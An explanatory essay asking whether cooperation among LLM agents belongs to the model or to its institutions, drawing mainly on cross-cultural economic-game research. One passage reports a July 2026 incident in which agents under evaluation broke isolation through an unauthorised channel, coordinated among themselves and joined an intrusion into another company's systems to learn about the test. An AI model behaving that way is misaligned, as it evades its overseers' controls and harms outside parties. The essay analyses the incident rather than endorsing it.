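# Is cooperative AI behaviour a property of the model or of its institutions?

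## What would it mean for cooperation to belong to the model or to its institutions?

In economics, cooperation means accepting a loss that gives a group a larger gain, and defection means declining to do so. People face this choice when they decide whether to pay taxes or look after a shared pasture, and LLM agents now face it too. An LLM agent is a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text) that a developer has set up to take actions and pursue a task. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues point out that such agents already share codebases, public databases and computing power, which any of them can overuse or leave the others to maintain.

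Some of these agents cooperate even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. One explanation is that training made the model cooperative in any setting. Another is that the cooperation comes from the institution, meaning the rules, enforcement, shared norms and reputation arrangements under which the agents interact. Both explanations can fit the same behaviour yet lead to opposite predictions about what the agent will do if the rules change.

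### The dilemma in tokens

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Researchers often study this with the public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a version in which four players receive 20 tokens each. Each player decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many tokens to put into a group project, and keeps the rest. Every token in the project then pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including anyone who put in nothing.

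Giamattei and Llavador (2020), in *Public goods game*, a classroom guide to the same experiment, write a player's income in one round as:

income = (20 − own contribution) + 0.4 × (total contribution of all four players)

A player who contributes one token gets 0.4 back, a loss of 0.6. The other three players also receive 0.4 each, so the group turns 1 token into 1.6. The contributor's loss is the same whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about tokens should keep all 20. If all four reason that way, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have had if everyone had contributed everything.

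| What the players do | Each contributor earns | Each player who keeps everything earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute 20, one keeps 20 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One contributes 20, three keep 20 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

The player with 44 tokens is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. Free-riding earns that player 12 tokens more than contributing would have, and leaves the three contributors with 8 fewer each. The dilemma depends on each contributed token returning 0.4 to each player. If it returned more than 1 to its contributor, selfish players would contribute too. If it returned less than 0.25 to each of the four, every contribution would reduce the group's total. Whoever sets the rules can therefore remove the dilemma by moving the return outside that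 range.

The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player version of the same problem. Two prisoners must each decide separately whether to confess. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. A common reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, is that individual and group rationality conflict here. Game theorists write the payoffs as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. The token game's payoffs follow the same order, at 44, 32, 20 and 8.

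In two further games, players divide a sum of money. *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) describes the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of the sum to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about income would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. In the dictator game, the responder cannot refuse, so a purely selfish proposer gives nothing.

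Neither game is strictly a social dilemma, because nothing the players do can increase the sum, but the two are useful together. A proposer who offers half in the ultimatum game may be generous or may only fear a refusal. In the dictator game the recipient cannot refuse, so generosity is the motive that remains. Having the same people play both games changes the rule but keeps the players fixed, and finding out where an AI agent's cooperation comes from requires roughly the same method.

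### What counts as the institution

Much later work starts from the economic historian Douglass North's definition of institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction" (North 1991, *Institutions*). These constraints include formal rules, such as laws and property rights, and informal ones, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. *Formal and informal institutions* (Hodgson 2025) finds that scholars nearly agree on a similar definition, a system of socially embedded rules and norms. In game-theoretic terms, North argued, effective institutions raise the benefits of cooperating or the costs of defecting. He thought that people usually find cooperation worthwhile when they deal with each other repeatedly, know how the others have behaved before, and are few in number, and that large groups of strangers who meet only once need more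 help from institutions to cooperate.

That help comes in three parts. One is enforcement, which means applying sanctions, or penalties imposed on an agent for what it did. Hodgson quotes a letter in which North separated formal rules, which courts "and things like that" enforce, from informal norms, which peers enforce by penalizing people who don't live up to them. Among AI agents, a platform's operator might take the place of the court by deducting credits or cutting off access.

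A norm is a shared expectation about what one should do, maintained by example, approval or sanction. Norms are harder than fines to classify as external to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. The individual brings a readiness to act on these expectations, but the expectations themselves depend on the group. Someone who joins a group with different expectations may therefore behave differently at once, without any change in the person.

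Reputation is a record of past conduct that reaches those who will deal with the agent next. It discourages defection by making it harm the agent's future dealings, so it works only if the agent has future dealings and keeps the same identity. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that this is a problem for AI because operators can copy agents, replace them or run them under changing identities, which weakens the effect of reputation and makes sanctions harder to enforce.

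A regime is one setting of the institution. Herrmann and colleagues' game had two regimes. In one, the round ended once the players had seen each other's contributions. In the other, the players could then assign each other deduction points, each of which took one token from the punisher and three from the target. The endowment and the 0.4 return were the same in both.

### What counts as the model

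The counterpart of a regime is a disposition, a tendency of the agent itself that shows across different situations. Observing agents under a single regime is not enough to identify a disposition, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. If one agent contributes 20 tokens because it gives weight to the others' income and another contributes 20 tokens to avoid a fine, no observer can tell them apart by their contributions while the fine is in force.

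The boundary between an agent and its institutions is less obvious for LLM agents than for people, whose bodies mark it. The model itself is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. To turn it into an agent, developers add software that processes inputs, manages the use of tools and returns results. The AI developer Anthropic calls this software an agent harness or scaffold in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), and notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model working together. The harness normally supplies a prompt, which is text that the model reads before it acts, and often a memory of earlier events.

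Prompt and memory lie between model and institution, and a cooperative act can depend on either. A reasonable test is whether the text travels with the agent, in which case it falls on the model's side. If an owner writes into the prompt that the agent must always keep its promises, the instruction is not in the weights, but it goes wherever the owner sends the agent. If a marketplace shows all arriving agents a notice that members keep their promises, the model reads much the same words, but they stay behind when the agent leaves. Likewise, a private note that a certain trader cheated last week travels with the agent, while a public list of cheats belongs to the market. The test leaves some awkward cases, such as a prompt that describes the game and also suggests how a good player behaves.

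The distinction between these cases matters in experiments. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, warn that the framing of a task, or the role a prompt suggests, can dramatically change how current models behave. An experimenter who changes the rules and rewrites the description at the same time will not know which of the two caused a change in behaviour.

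Training makes the distinction even harder to draw, because what began as an institution can become a disposition. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that children take in the norms of those around them until conforming becomes a lasting disposition that no longer depends on the consequences. Something similar could happen to a language model trained on text full of human norms. Perrault and Wilder leave open the possibility that models have inherited a concern for other agents from this early training.

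### Three possible answers

A little algebra shows how the answers differ. Take the token game and add an outside enforcer who charges a fine of f for every token a player keeps back. Let w be the weight that an agent gives to a token in another player's hands, compared with a token in its own. An agent with w = 0 is purely selfish, and one with w above zero is a prosocial agent, which gives weight to others' payoffs as well as its own. Contributing one more token costs the agent 0.6, gives the other three players 1.2 between them and saves the fine. The agent contributes when

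1.2w + f > 0.6

Without a fine, the agent contributes only if w is above 0.5, meaning it values another player's token at more than half of one of its own. With a fine above 0.6 per token, even a purely selfish agent contributes. With a smaller fine, whether the agent contributes depends on both w and the size of the fine, as the following invented examples show for two models, A and B.

| Where cooperation belongs | Weights and fine | Model A contributes | Model B contributes |
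|---|---|---|---|
| To the model | A: w = 0.6; B: w = 0; f = 0.3 | 20 without the fine, 20 with it | 0 without the fine, 0 with it |
| To the institution | A: w = 0.3; B: w = 0; f = 0.7 | 0 without the fine, 20 with it | 0 without the fine, 20 with it |
| To the pairing | A: w = 0.3; B: w = 0; f = 0.3 | 0 without the fine, 20 with it | 0 without the fine, 0 with it |

If cooperation belongs to the model, an agent that cooperates under one set of rules will also cooperate under another. How much it cooperates depends far more on the model than on the rules. A developer who holds this view will try to produce cooperation through training, and will expect a well-trained agent to behave decently even when nobody is watching.

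If cooperation belongs to the institution, behaviour depends on the rules rather than on which agents take part. Törnberg's premise is that the same population can produce very different outcomes under different institutional arrangements. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds a programme on this premise, using monitoring, prizes and sanctions to change the payoffs of a whole collective of agents. The approach is attractive in practice because nobody needs to know what goes on inside the model. *Teaming Up with AI*, a 2026 chapter on coordination and cooperation, recommends something similar. It advises treating an AI agent as a rational player with its own incentives, and calls this assumption "future-proof" because better models will fit it more closely.

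The weakness of relying on incentives is that a fine in tokens deters only an agent that acts as though tokens matter to it. Experimenters can pay human subjects in money, but as Perrault and Wilder observe, models cannot receive such payments, and it is unclear what they want. A more capable model may well pursue its aims more rationally, but those aims may not include avoiding the fine.

If cooperation belongs to the pairing, the effect of a rule depends on which model it is applied to. The same fine can make one model contribute fully and have no effect on another. *What Are Institutions* (Hodgson, 2006) notes that human institutions differ in how sensitive they are to the personalities of the people in them. Keeping to one side of the road works with almost any driver who would rather not crash. The deduction points in the token game depend more on who is playing. Five of them cut a free-rider's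 44 tokens to 29, less than the 32 that contributing would have brought, so the penalty is large enough to make contributing the better choice. But the punisher must spend five tokens to impose it and, in a single round, gets nothing back. Purely selfish players would therefore never punish, and a group of them would behave as if the rule did not exist.

The inequality also makes the three answers look less like rivals, because each holds for some values of w and f. Which one applies depends on how much models differ and how strong the institutions around them are. The inequality treats the weight w as fixed, but a regime might change it. For instance, an agent that reads about fines might come to treat the game as purely commercial. In that case the pairing would matter even more than the table suggests.

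### Why the answer matters for testing

Developers test an agent in one setting and deploy it in another. A company might test a purchasing agent in a trial market that records every trade and closes the account of any agent that cheats, then release it into an open market that does neither. If the cooperation in the trial belongs to the model, it will carry over to the open market. If it belongs to the institution, the company has learned that the trial market's rules work, but very little about its agent. In that case, though, the operator of the trial market could admit a new model without much worry.

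Cooperation takes the most tests to study if it depends on the pairing of model and regime. With five models and four regimes, researchers would need five tests if only the model mattered, four if only the regime did, and twenty if the combination matters. Groups that mix different models would add more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept something like this workload when they argue that researchers should evaluate the "model-in-institution", because agents that behave well individually can still do harm together. In a 2026 dispute, they argue for institutional design against those who would rather build prosocial agents.

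An incident from July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell from behaviour alone what causes cooperation, and how cooperation within a group can harm those outside it. According to Törnberg, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and shared discoveries. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the evaluation.

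Some of these agents appeared to give up part of their own chance of success to help the others. Perrault and Wilder ask what explains this. The agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake, they may have been pursuing goals they happened to share, or they may have found it easy to coordinate because they were near-copies of one another. These explanations predict different behaviour when the agents' interests conflict. An agent that cares about its group should keep helping a copy whose reward is opposed to its own, while an agent that helped only because the copy shared its goals should stop. Perrault and Wilder judge that the public evidence from July would make it difficult to tell which kind of agent OpenAI had.

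## What do economic games played in many human societies show?

Economists have faced a similar difficulty in explaining why people cooperate. By the late 1990s, hundreds of experiments had shown that players give away money they could keep and pay to punish others who treat them unfairly. But nearly all the players were university students, so their behaviour might have come from a disposition all humans share or from the fairly similar societies they grew up in. To find out which, researchers needed players who lived under very different institutions.

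### The same games in 15 societies

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results of a project that ran the ultimatum, public goods and dictator games in 15 small-scale societies, and Henrich and colleagues published a fuller account in 2005. The idea came from a surprising 1996 finding that the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, made much lower ultimatum offers than students anywhere. Twelve field researchers then recruited players in 12 countries. Three of the societies lived mainly by foraging, six by slash-and-burn farming, four by herding and two by small-scale settled farming.

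People in all the societies played the ultimatum game, with 564 pairs in total. Players did not know who their partner was, and each pair played only once. The stake was worth at least a day's local wages. The researchers checked that people understood the game and excluded those who did not.

Students' average offer is usually 40% to 45% of the stake, and they refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. Mean offers in the 15 societies ranged from 25% to 57%, and in some societies nobody refused an offer. No society fitted the prediction for purely selfish players.

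The project had people in different societies play under nearly the same rules, so differences in their offers must come mostly from what the players brought to the game. This may include habits they learned under the institutions at home, so the results do not show that cooperation is a property of the individual.

### Offers, refusals and daily life

Seven of the societies show how much the results varied.

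| Society | Mean offer | Refusals of any offer | Refusals of offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 | no such offers |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | 4 of 20 (mock offers) | 3 of 8 (mock offers) |

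These are the 2005 figures. The 2001 paper differs slightly on some of them, and puts the Aché mean at 51%.

Machiguenga families produce nearly everything they need and rarely cooperate or share with outsiders. They also show little fear of social sanctions. In an ultimatum game, more than three quarters of their offers were below 30% of the stake, yet responders refused only one. In a public goods game, they contributed 22% on average, and nobody contributed everything. Students at the University of Michigan contributed 43% with the same instructions and experimenters.

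People in Lamalera hunt whales in large canoes with crews of a dozen or more. After a successful hunt, one person cuts the catch into fixed shares for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others in the community. The ethnographer ran the ultimatum game there with cigarettes instead of money, to avoid the appearance of gambling, and the stake was worth ten days' wages. Of the proposers, 63% offered exactly half, and most of the rest offered more. Henrich and colleagues suggest that dividing the stake may have felt like dividing a whale. Responders' refusals are harder to interpret, because the ethnographer replaced the real offers with mock ones that averaged 30% of the stake.

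The Aché and the Hadza share meat in different ways. An Aché hunter often leaves his kill outside the camp for others to find, and gives up his own share when they divide it. Some Hadza hunters wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters, while others share because they fear gossip and ostracism if they refuse. The games showed a similar contrast. Most Aché proposers offered 40% or 50% although nobody refused an offer, while many Hadza proposers made low offers, which responders often refused.

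The Orma, who herd livestock, recognised the public goods game at once. They called it the "harambee game", after the collections their villages hold to pay for a school or a road. They contributed 58% on average, and a quarter of the players contributed everything.

Among the Au and their neighbours the Gnau, proposers sometimes offered more than half, and responders refused these offers about as often as low ones. In much of Melanesia, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in a subordinate position and creates an obligation to repay it when the giver chooses. A responder who expects a large offer to create such a debt has more reason to refuse it.

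These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. In the Aché case, the experimenter also explained the game by comparing it to the way the Aché divide the fat of hunted animals. The players may have treated the money like meat partly because of this comparison.

### Generosity or fear of refusal

Henrich and colleagues tested whether fear of refusal could explain the high ultimatum offers. They used the refusals in each society to estimate the offer that would have earned a proposer the most money on average. In every society where they could make this estimate, the mean offer was higher than the estimated offer, although in about half of these societies the difference could have been due to chance.

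However, proposers did not know the true refusal rates and may have offered more out of caution. Under the most pessimistic of 1,000 simulated estimates of those rates, a Machiguenga proposer would have earned the most by offering 25%, and the actual mean offer was 26%. The ultimatum game results alone therefore cannot establish that people were generous.

Three of the societies played the dictator game, which removes the threat of refusal. Mean offers fell from 44% to 31% among the Orma, from 33% to 20% among the Hadza and from 37% to 32% among the Tsimane. Most of the giving remained, which suggests that much of it did not depend on the threat. Offers fell less among the Tsimane, whose responders had never refused an offer, than among the Hadza, whose responders often had. This fits the view that the effect of a rule depends on who is playing, although three societies are too few to show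 a general pattern.

### Markets and shared work

The researchers expected two features of economic life to affect sharing. The first, payoffs to cooperation, measured how much people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside the immediate family. The second, market integration, measured how often they buy and sell. The researchers reasoned that people who produce things together need ways to divide them, and that frequent traders get used to dealing fairly with strangers.

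The field researchers ranked the societies by standing in a line. Each compared the society they had studied with their neighbours' societies and changed places until nobody needed to move. They did this before analysing the data but after running the games, and Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings were subjective. Swapping any two adjacent societies made little difference to the results.

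Henrich and colleagues reported in 2001 that payoffs to cooperation and market integration together explained 68% of the variation between societies in mean ultimatum offers. The 2005 paper reported 47%, partly because it replaced market integration with an index that also included settlement size and political complexity. The 47% is also corrected for the number of explanatory measures. With 17 groups and two measures, the uncorrected figure would be about 54%, so the correction accounts for only part of the gap.

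The 2005 analysis gives this equation for a society's mean offer, as a percentage of the stake:

mean offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × (payoffs to cooperation) + 1.2 × (aggregate market integration)

Putting the published scores into the equation shows where it does well and where it fails.

| Society | Payoffs to cooperation | Aggregate market integration | Offer from the equation | Actual mean offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
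| Quichua (Ecuador) | 1 | 2 | 31% | 25% |
| Achuar (Ecuador) | 1 | 2.5 | 31% | 43% |
| Machiguenga | 1 | 4.5 | 34% | 26% |
| Hadza | 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 33% |
| Orma | 2 | 9.25 | 41% | 44% |
| Aché | 6 | 5 | 45% | 48% |
| Lamalera | 7 | 9 | 52% | 57% |

The equation gets the broad order right but cannot explain the difference in offers between the Quichua and the Achuar. These two groups live in the same community, often marry each other and have nearly the same scores. The same researcher ran the game for both and paired players from the two groups at random, so proposers in each faced the same chance of refusal. Yet Achuar proposers offered 43% and Quichua proposers only 25%.

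Across all the societies, a proposer's sex, age, education and relative wealth did not predict offers once the analysis accounted for the proposer's society. In a few societies, individual traits did matter. For example, Tsimane men offered somewhat more than Tsimane women, and richer Orma men contributed more to the public good. The researchers examined wealth in 12 data sets and found an effect only in the Orma one.

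Most of the variation in individual offers, about 88%, was among people within the same society, and the measured traits did not explain it. Differences between societies made up only the other 12%. If the two economic measures explain about half of that 12%, they account for roughly 6% of the variation in individual offers. Some of the rest may be chance, since each person made only one offer, but some may reflect dispositions that nobody measured.

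### Who pays to punish

The team then ran a second round of games with more uniform procedures. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports results from 1,762 adults in 15 populations, some of which had also taken part in the first round. In the new ultimatum game, responders decided in advance which offers they would refuse, so the team learned how each person would treat a low offer even if the proposer made a generous one.

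The researchers added a third-party punishment game, in which a bystander can pay to punish another player for being selfish. Suppose the first player has $100 to divide and gives $10 to the second. The bystander starts with $50 and can spend $10 to reduce the first player's money by $30. If the bystander punishes, the three end up with $60, $10 and $40 instead of $90, $10 and $50, so a purely selfish bystander would never do it.

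People in every population punished low offers more often than equal ones, but the rates varied widely. Overall, 56.5% of responders refused an offer of 10%. Fewer than 15% refused it in five populations, and more than 60% did in four others. About two thirds of bystanders spent money to punish a first player who gave nothing. The share ranged from about 28% among the Tsimane and the Hadza to more than 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli, two farming populations in Kenya.

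Henrich and colleagues examined how much of this variation individual traits (sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth) could explain. They looked at the lowest offer that each person would leave unpunished.

| What the analysis includes | Variation explained, ultimatum game | Variation explained, third-party game |
|---|---|---|
| Population only | 34.4% | 38.2% |
| Population and individual traits | 41.5% | 41% |
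| Individual traits only | 15.8% | 11% |

A person's population therefore predicted their behaviour better than all six traits combined. Adding the traits to population raised the share of variation explained by only seven percentage points in the ultimatum game and three in the third-party game. Population also explained more of the variation in punishment in the second round than in offers in the first, although the two rounds used different methods and samples.

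Populations that punished more also gave more in the dictator game, where nobody could punish them. A ten-percentage-point increase in a population's average lowest acceptable offer in the third-party game was associated with dictator offers 1.7 to 3.1 points higher, depending on the statistical method. This could be because punishment supports a norm of sharing that people then follow even when they can't be punished, but a strong norm could equally cause both the sharing and the punishment.

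Players sometimes punished people who had not been selfish. In six of the 14 non-student populations, some responders refused offers above half, and did so more often the larger the offer. Herrmann and colleagues also found that, in public goods games, players in some cities punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had.

### Markets, religion and community size

Henrich et al. (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, used the second round to test the market explanation with a better measure than ranking societies by discussion. They calculated the percentage of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished, and averaged this for each community. The average was zero among the Hadza and 100% in rural Missouri and in Accra, Ghana.

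Communities that bought more of their food made higher offers in all three games. Where the share of calories purchased was 20 percentage points higher, people offered about 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the stake. If the relationship is linear, people in a community that buys all its food would offer 10 to 17 points more than people in one that buys none. These estimates adjust for religion, age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. They are based on hundreds of individual offers, but market integration varied only between communities, and no game had data from more than 30 communities.

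People who practised Islam or Christianity offered about 6 to 10 percentage points more than people who followed a local religion or none, though this did not hold for every measure. The evidence on religion is also limited, despite the number of players, because in ten of the 15 populations at least 97% of the sample belonged to one of the two religions. The Hadza were the only population in which nobody did, and they also bought no food, which makes it harder to separate the effect of religion from the effect of buying food.

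The third result was that people in larger communities punished unfair offers more. Henrich and his co-authors had predicted this because reputation sustains norms less well as a community grows, so people have to punish bad behaviour directly.

Later evidence from China supports the part of this argument about reputation. In *Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran a donation game with 501 people in 17 communities, from small villages to large cities. People gave more in small, stable communities, where reputation should matter more. This result is compatible with the 2010 finding, which was about punishment, but harder to reconcile with the 2005 market index, in which larger settlements counted as more integrated and higher scores were associated with higher offers.

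### Does the society explain the behaviour?

One objection is that the differences came from the researchers rather than the players. In the first round, some researchers explained the game to a whole group and others to one person at a time, and only some paid people for turning up. Henrich and colleagues replied that societies still differed when one researcher used the same procedure in each. In that researcher's games, the mean offer was 26% among the Machiguenga, 34% among Mapuche farmers in Chile and 48% among students in Los Angeles. The second round, which used a more uniform procedure, also produced results very similar to the first round's among the Hadza and the Tsimane. Procedure is therefore unlikely to explain most of the variation, although it may have affected individual cases such as the Aché.

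Trading may teach people to treat strangers fairly, but markets may also spread more easily among people who already do. Henrich and colleagues accepted that they could not tell which came first, and that they were far from a good explanation of the link between markets and fairness.

A third possibility is that fair-minded people move to places with markets. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* (2013) cites research in 57 Ethiopian communities where customary rights tied people to their land. Fairness towards strangers still rose with market integration, so migration is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This evidence does not rule out that markets grew fastest in communities that were already fair.

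It is also unclear whether markets are the feature that matters. In the 2005 rankings, market integration correlated at 0.93 with the importance of dealings between strangers and at 0.91 with political complexity, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched perfectly. With so few societies, no statistical method can reliably separate influences that rise and fall together so closely. Purchased calories are a more objective measure, but they don't show whom a family trades with, so a family that buys all its food from one shopkeeper it has known for years would still score high.

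If markets teach fairness, people who take part in them more should usually be fairer than their neighbours. The evidence for this is mixed. Wage labour had no significant relationship with ultimatum offers in six of the societies, though Orma who worked for wages offered more. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* (2020), which reviews later work, describes the anthropologist David Tracer's support for the market explanation as weak. It also notes that Jean Ensminger, who ran the Orma games, found that market exposure predicted offers in both the ultimatum and dictator games.

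Henrich and colleagues replied that norms spread by imitation. If successful traders treat strangers fairly and others copy them, the whole community can become fairer, including people who never trade. Fairness would then differ between communities but not necessarily within them. This answer is coherent, but it makes the market explanation harder to test on individuals.

Comparing villages avoids that problem, but these comparisons also gave the market explanation little support. Michael Gurven ran games in five Tsimane villages at different distances from San Borja, the only nearby source of shop goods and paid work. Distance from town did not predict what people offered or contributed. The best predictor was which village they lived in. Lamba and Mace reported in 2011 that villages within a single ethnic group can differ as much as whole societies do.

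Offers among the Hadza also varied from camp to camp. They averaged 40% in the largest camp and 27% in the smaller ones, even though people often move between camps. Institutions could still matter, since a village or camp can have its own norms, but these differences show that a society's average may be a poor guide to the institutions its members live under.

### A disposition or a familiar practice

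If everyday institutions do affect how people play, they could do so in two ways. People might acquire a general disposition to be fair, or they might look for a familiar practice that resembles the game and follow that practice's norms. The first kind of cooperation should carry over to most new settings, and the second only to settings that look familiar.

The Orma results offer a rare test of whether players were following a familiar practice or a general disposition to be generous. Players had likened the public goods game to a harambee, in which richer households are expected to give more, and wealthier Orma did contribute more in that game. They did not offer more in the ultimatum game, which players had not likened to a harambee. If the rich were more generous in general, they should have given more in both games. The test is small, with only 24 players in the public goods game, but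 it favours familiar practice as the explanation.

Ensminger also pointed out that villages penalize people who fail to contribute to a harambee, whereas the game had no penalty. If people contributed because they likened the game to a harambee, an institution affected their behaviour even without its penalties. An observer who knew only the rules of the game might have attributed their generosity to character.

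The economist Ken Binmore, in a commentary on the 2005 paper, argued that this kind of generosity is temporary because players start with whatever norm the game brings to mind, then learn what pays. He cited an experiment in which about 90% of players were free-riding after ten rounds of a public goods game. Henrich and colleagues replied that players may stop contributing because they are angry at free-riders, whom they can punish in a basic public goods game only by giving less. When another experimenter reshuffled the groups and restarted the game, contributions rose again to about half of the maximum. Learning alone cannot explain the decline, because players who had learned that free-riding pays would have kept doing it after the restart.

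In experiments with students, players contributed less when experimenters presented a public goods game as a joint investment than when they presented it as a contribution to a social event, although the payoffs were identical. Henrich and colleagues also describe a public goods experiment in which reducing anonymity made students from mainland China and Hong Kong very cooperative, while Canadian students behaved much as before.

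## Why does the same punishment rule help in one society and fail in another?

Herrmann and colleagues found a similar contrast between populations when they changed the punishment rule in 16 cities across 15 countries. Their players were 1,120 university students, so they were much more alike in age, education and social class than the people of the small-scale societies.

In each city, groups of four played ten rounds of the token game without punishment and ten with it, usually in that order, and each group stayed together for all twenty. In the punishment rounds, players could assign each of the others up to ten deduction points. Each point took one token from the punisher and three from the target, and nobody learned who had punished them.

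### One rule, 16 cities

Punishment nearly doubled contributions in Boston and made almost no difference in Muscat. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for nine of the cities, ordered by their level of antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

| City | Rank for antisocial punishment (1 = least) | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
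|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1 | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 2 | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 3 | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Chengdu | 5 | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Copenhagen | 8 | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Samara | 13 | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 14 | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 15 | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 16 | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

When nobody could punish, players in Muscat contributed slightly more than players in Boston. Those rounds alone gave no reason to expect that the punishment rule would work in one city and not the other.

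Across all 16 cities, average contributions ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens without punishment and from 5.7 to 18 with it. Contributions rose with punishment in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and did not change significantly in the other five. In earlier, similar experiments in the United States and Western Europe, punishment had always raised contributions. Some of the increase may come from the order of the games, since contributions often recover when a game restarts. But the order was much the same everywhere, so it cannot explain why Boston and Muscat differ.

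Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010), in *Culture and cooperation*, sorted the cities into six cultural areas. Differences between these areas explained 3.9% of the variation in contributions without punishment and 21.3% with it. Differences between individuals within the same group explained 16% without punishment and 12.7% with it. So cultural differences mattered little until the rules let players punish each other, as one would expect if cooperation depends on the combination of population and rule.

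### Who punishes contributors

Players punished free-riders fairly similarly in every city, but their treatment of contributors varied. People who contributed more than their punisher received almost no deduction points in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but many in Riyadh, Athens and Muscat. In some cities, players punished contributors as harshly as free-riders. Cities with more of this antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites.

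A city's average level of antisocial punishment could come from everyone punishing contributors a little or from a few people punishing them often. To find out which, Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni used a statistical model to sort players into types by how they punished (*Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, 2019). Two types fitted the data best. About 65% of players punished only free-riders, and about 35% punished both free-riders and contributors. The second type made up more than half of the players in Muscat and Riyadh but less than a fifth in Nottingham and Copenhagen.

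When the researchers classified players separately on the first five and last five rounds, about three quarters stayed in the same type. That looks like a disposition, at least over ten rounds. The types fit less well in Athens and Istanbul, because only 24% of players there belonged to the type that punished contributors, yet antisocial punishment was the second highest of the six cultural areas.

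The definition of antisocial punishment is also broader than the name implies. If two players keep all their tokens and one punishes the other, the punishment counts as antisocial because their contributions are equal. Herrmann and colleagues accept that some of this punishment may have been an attempt to make the target contribute more. In most cities, players who contributed more than their punisher were punished less than those who contributed the same amount, which fits this explanation.

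### How punishment can cost more than it yields

Antisocial punishment often begins when a contributor punishes a free-rider, who may then contribute more or take revenge. Players did not know who had punished them, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess, and high contributors were the most likely suspects. In the combined data from all 16 cities, players who received more punishment in one round carried out more antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities and weak or absent in the rest.

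Revenge also discourages contributing, because free-riders who see contributors being punished have less reason to join them, and contributors have a reason to give less. In cities with more antisocial punishment, low contributors raised their contributions less for each punishment point they received (rank correlation −0.87). Herrmann and colleagues suggest that players in different cities may also have felt different amounts of shame when punished.

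The cost to the group follows from the rules. Four players start with 80 tokens between them, each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, and each deduction point destroys four tokens:

group earnings = 80 + 0.6 × (total contributions) − 4 × (deduction points)

A deduction point therefore pays for itself only if it leads to almost seven extra tokens of contributions (4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 6.7).

In a hypothetical group, A, B and C contribute 10 tokens each and D contributes nothing. Without punishment, D earns 32 tokens, the others earn 22 each and the group earns 98. If A, B and C each assign D two punishment points, D's earnings fall to 14, theirs fall to 20 each, and the group's total falls to 74. This is less than the 80 tokens the group would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

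Whether the punishment was worthwhile depends on what D does next.

| Round | If D starts contributing | Group earnings | If D retaliates | Group earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C contribute 10 each and give D 6 points | 74 | A, B and C contribute 10 each and give D 6 points | 74 |
| 2 | All four contribute 10 | 104 | A, B and C contribute 10 each; D contributes 0 and gives them 2 points each | 74 |
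| 3 | All four contribute 15 | 116 | A, B and C cut their contributions to 5; D contributes 0 | 89 |
| Total | | 294 | | 237 |

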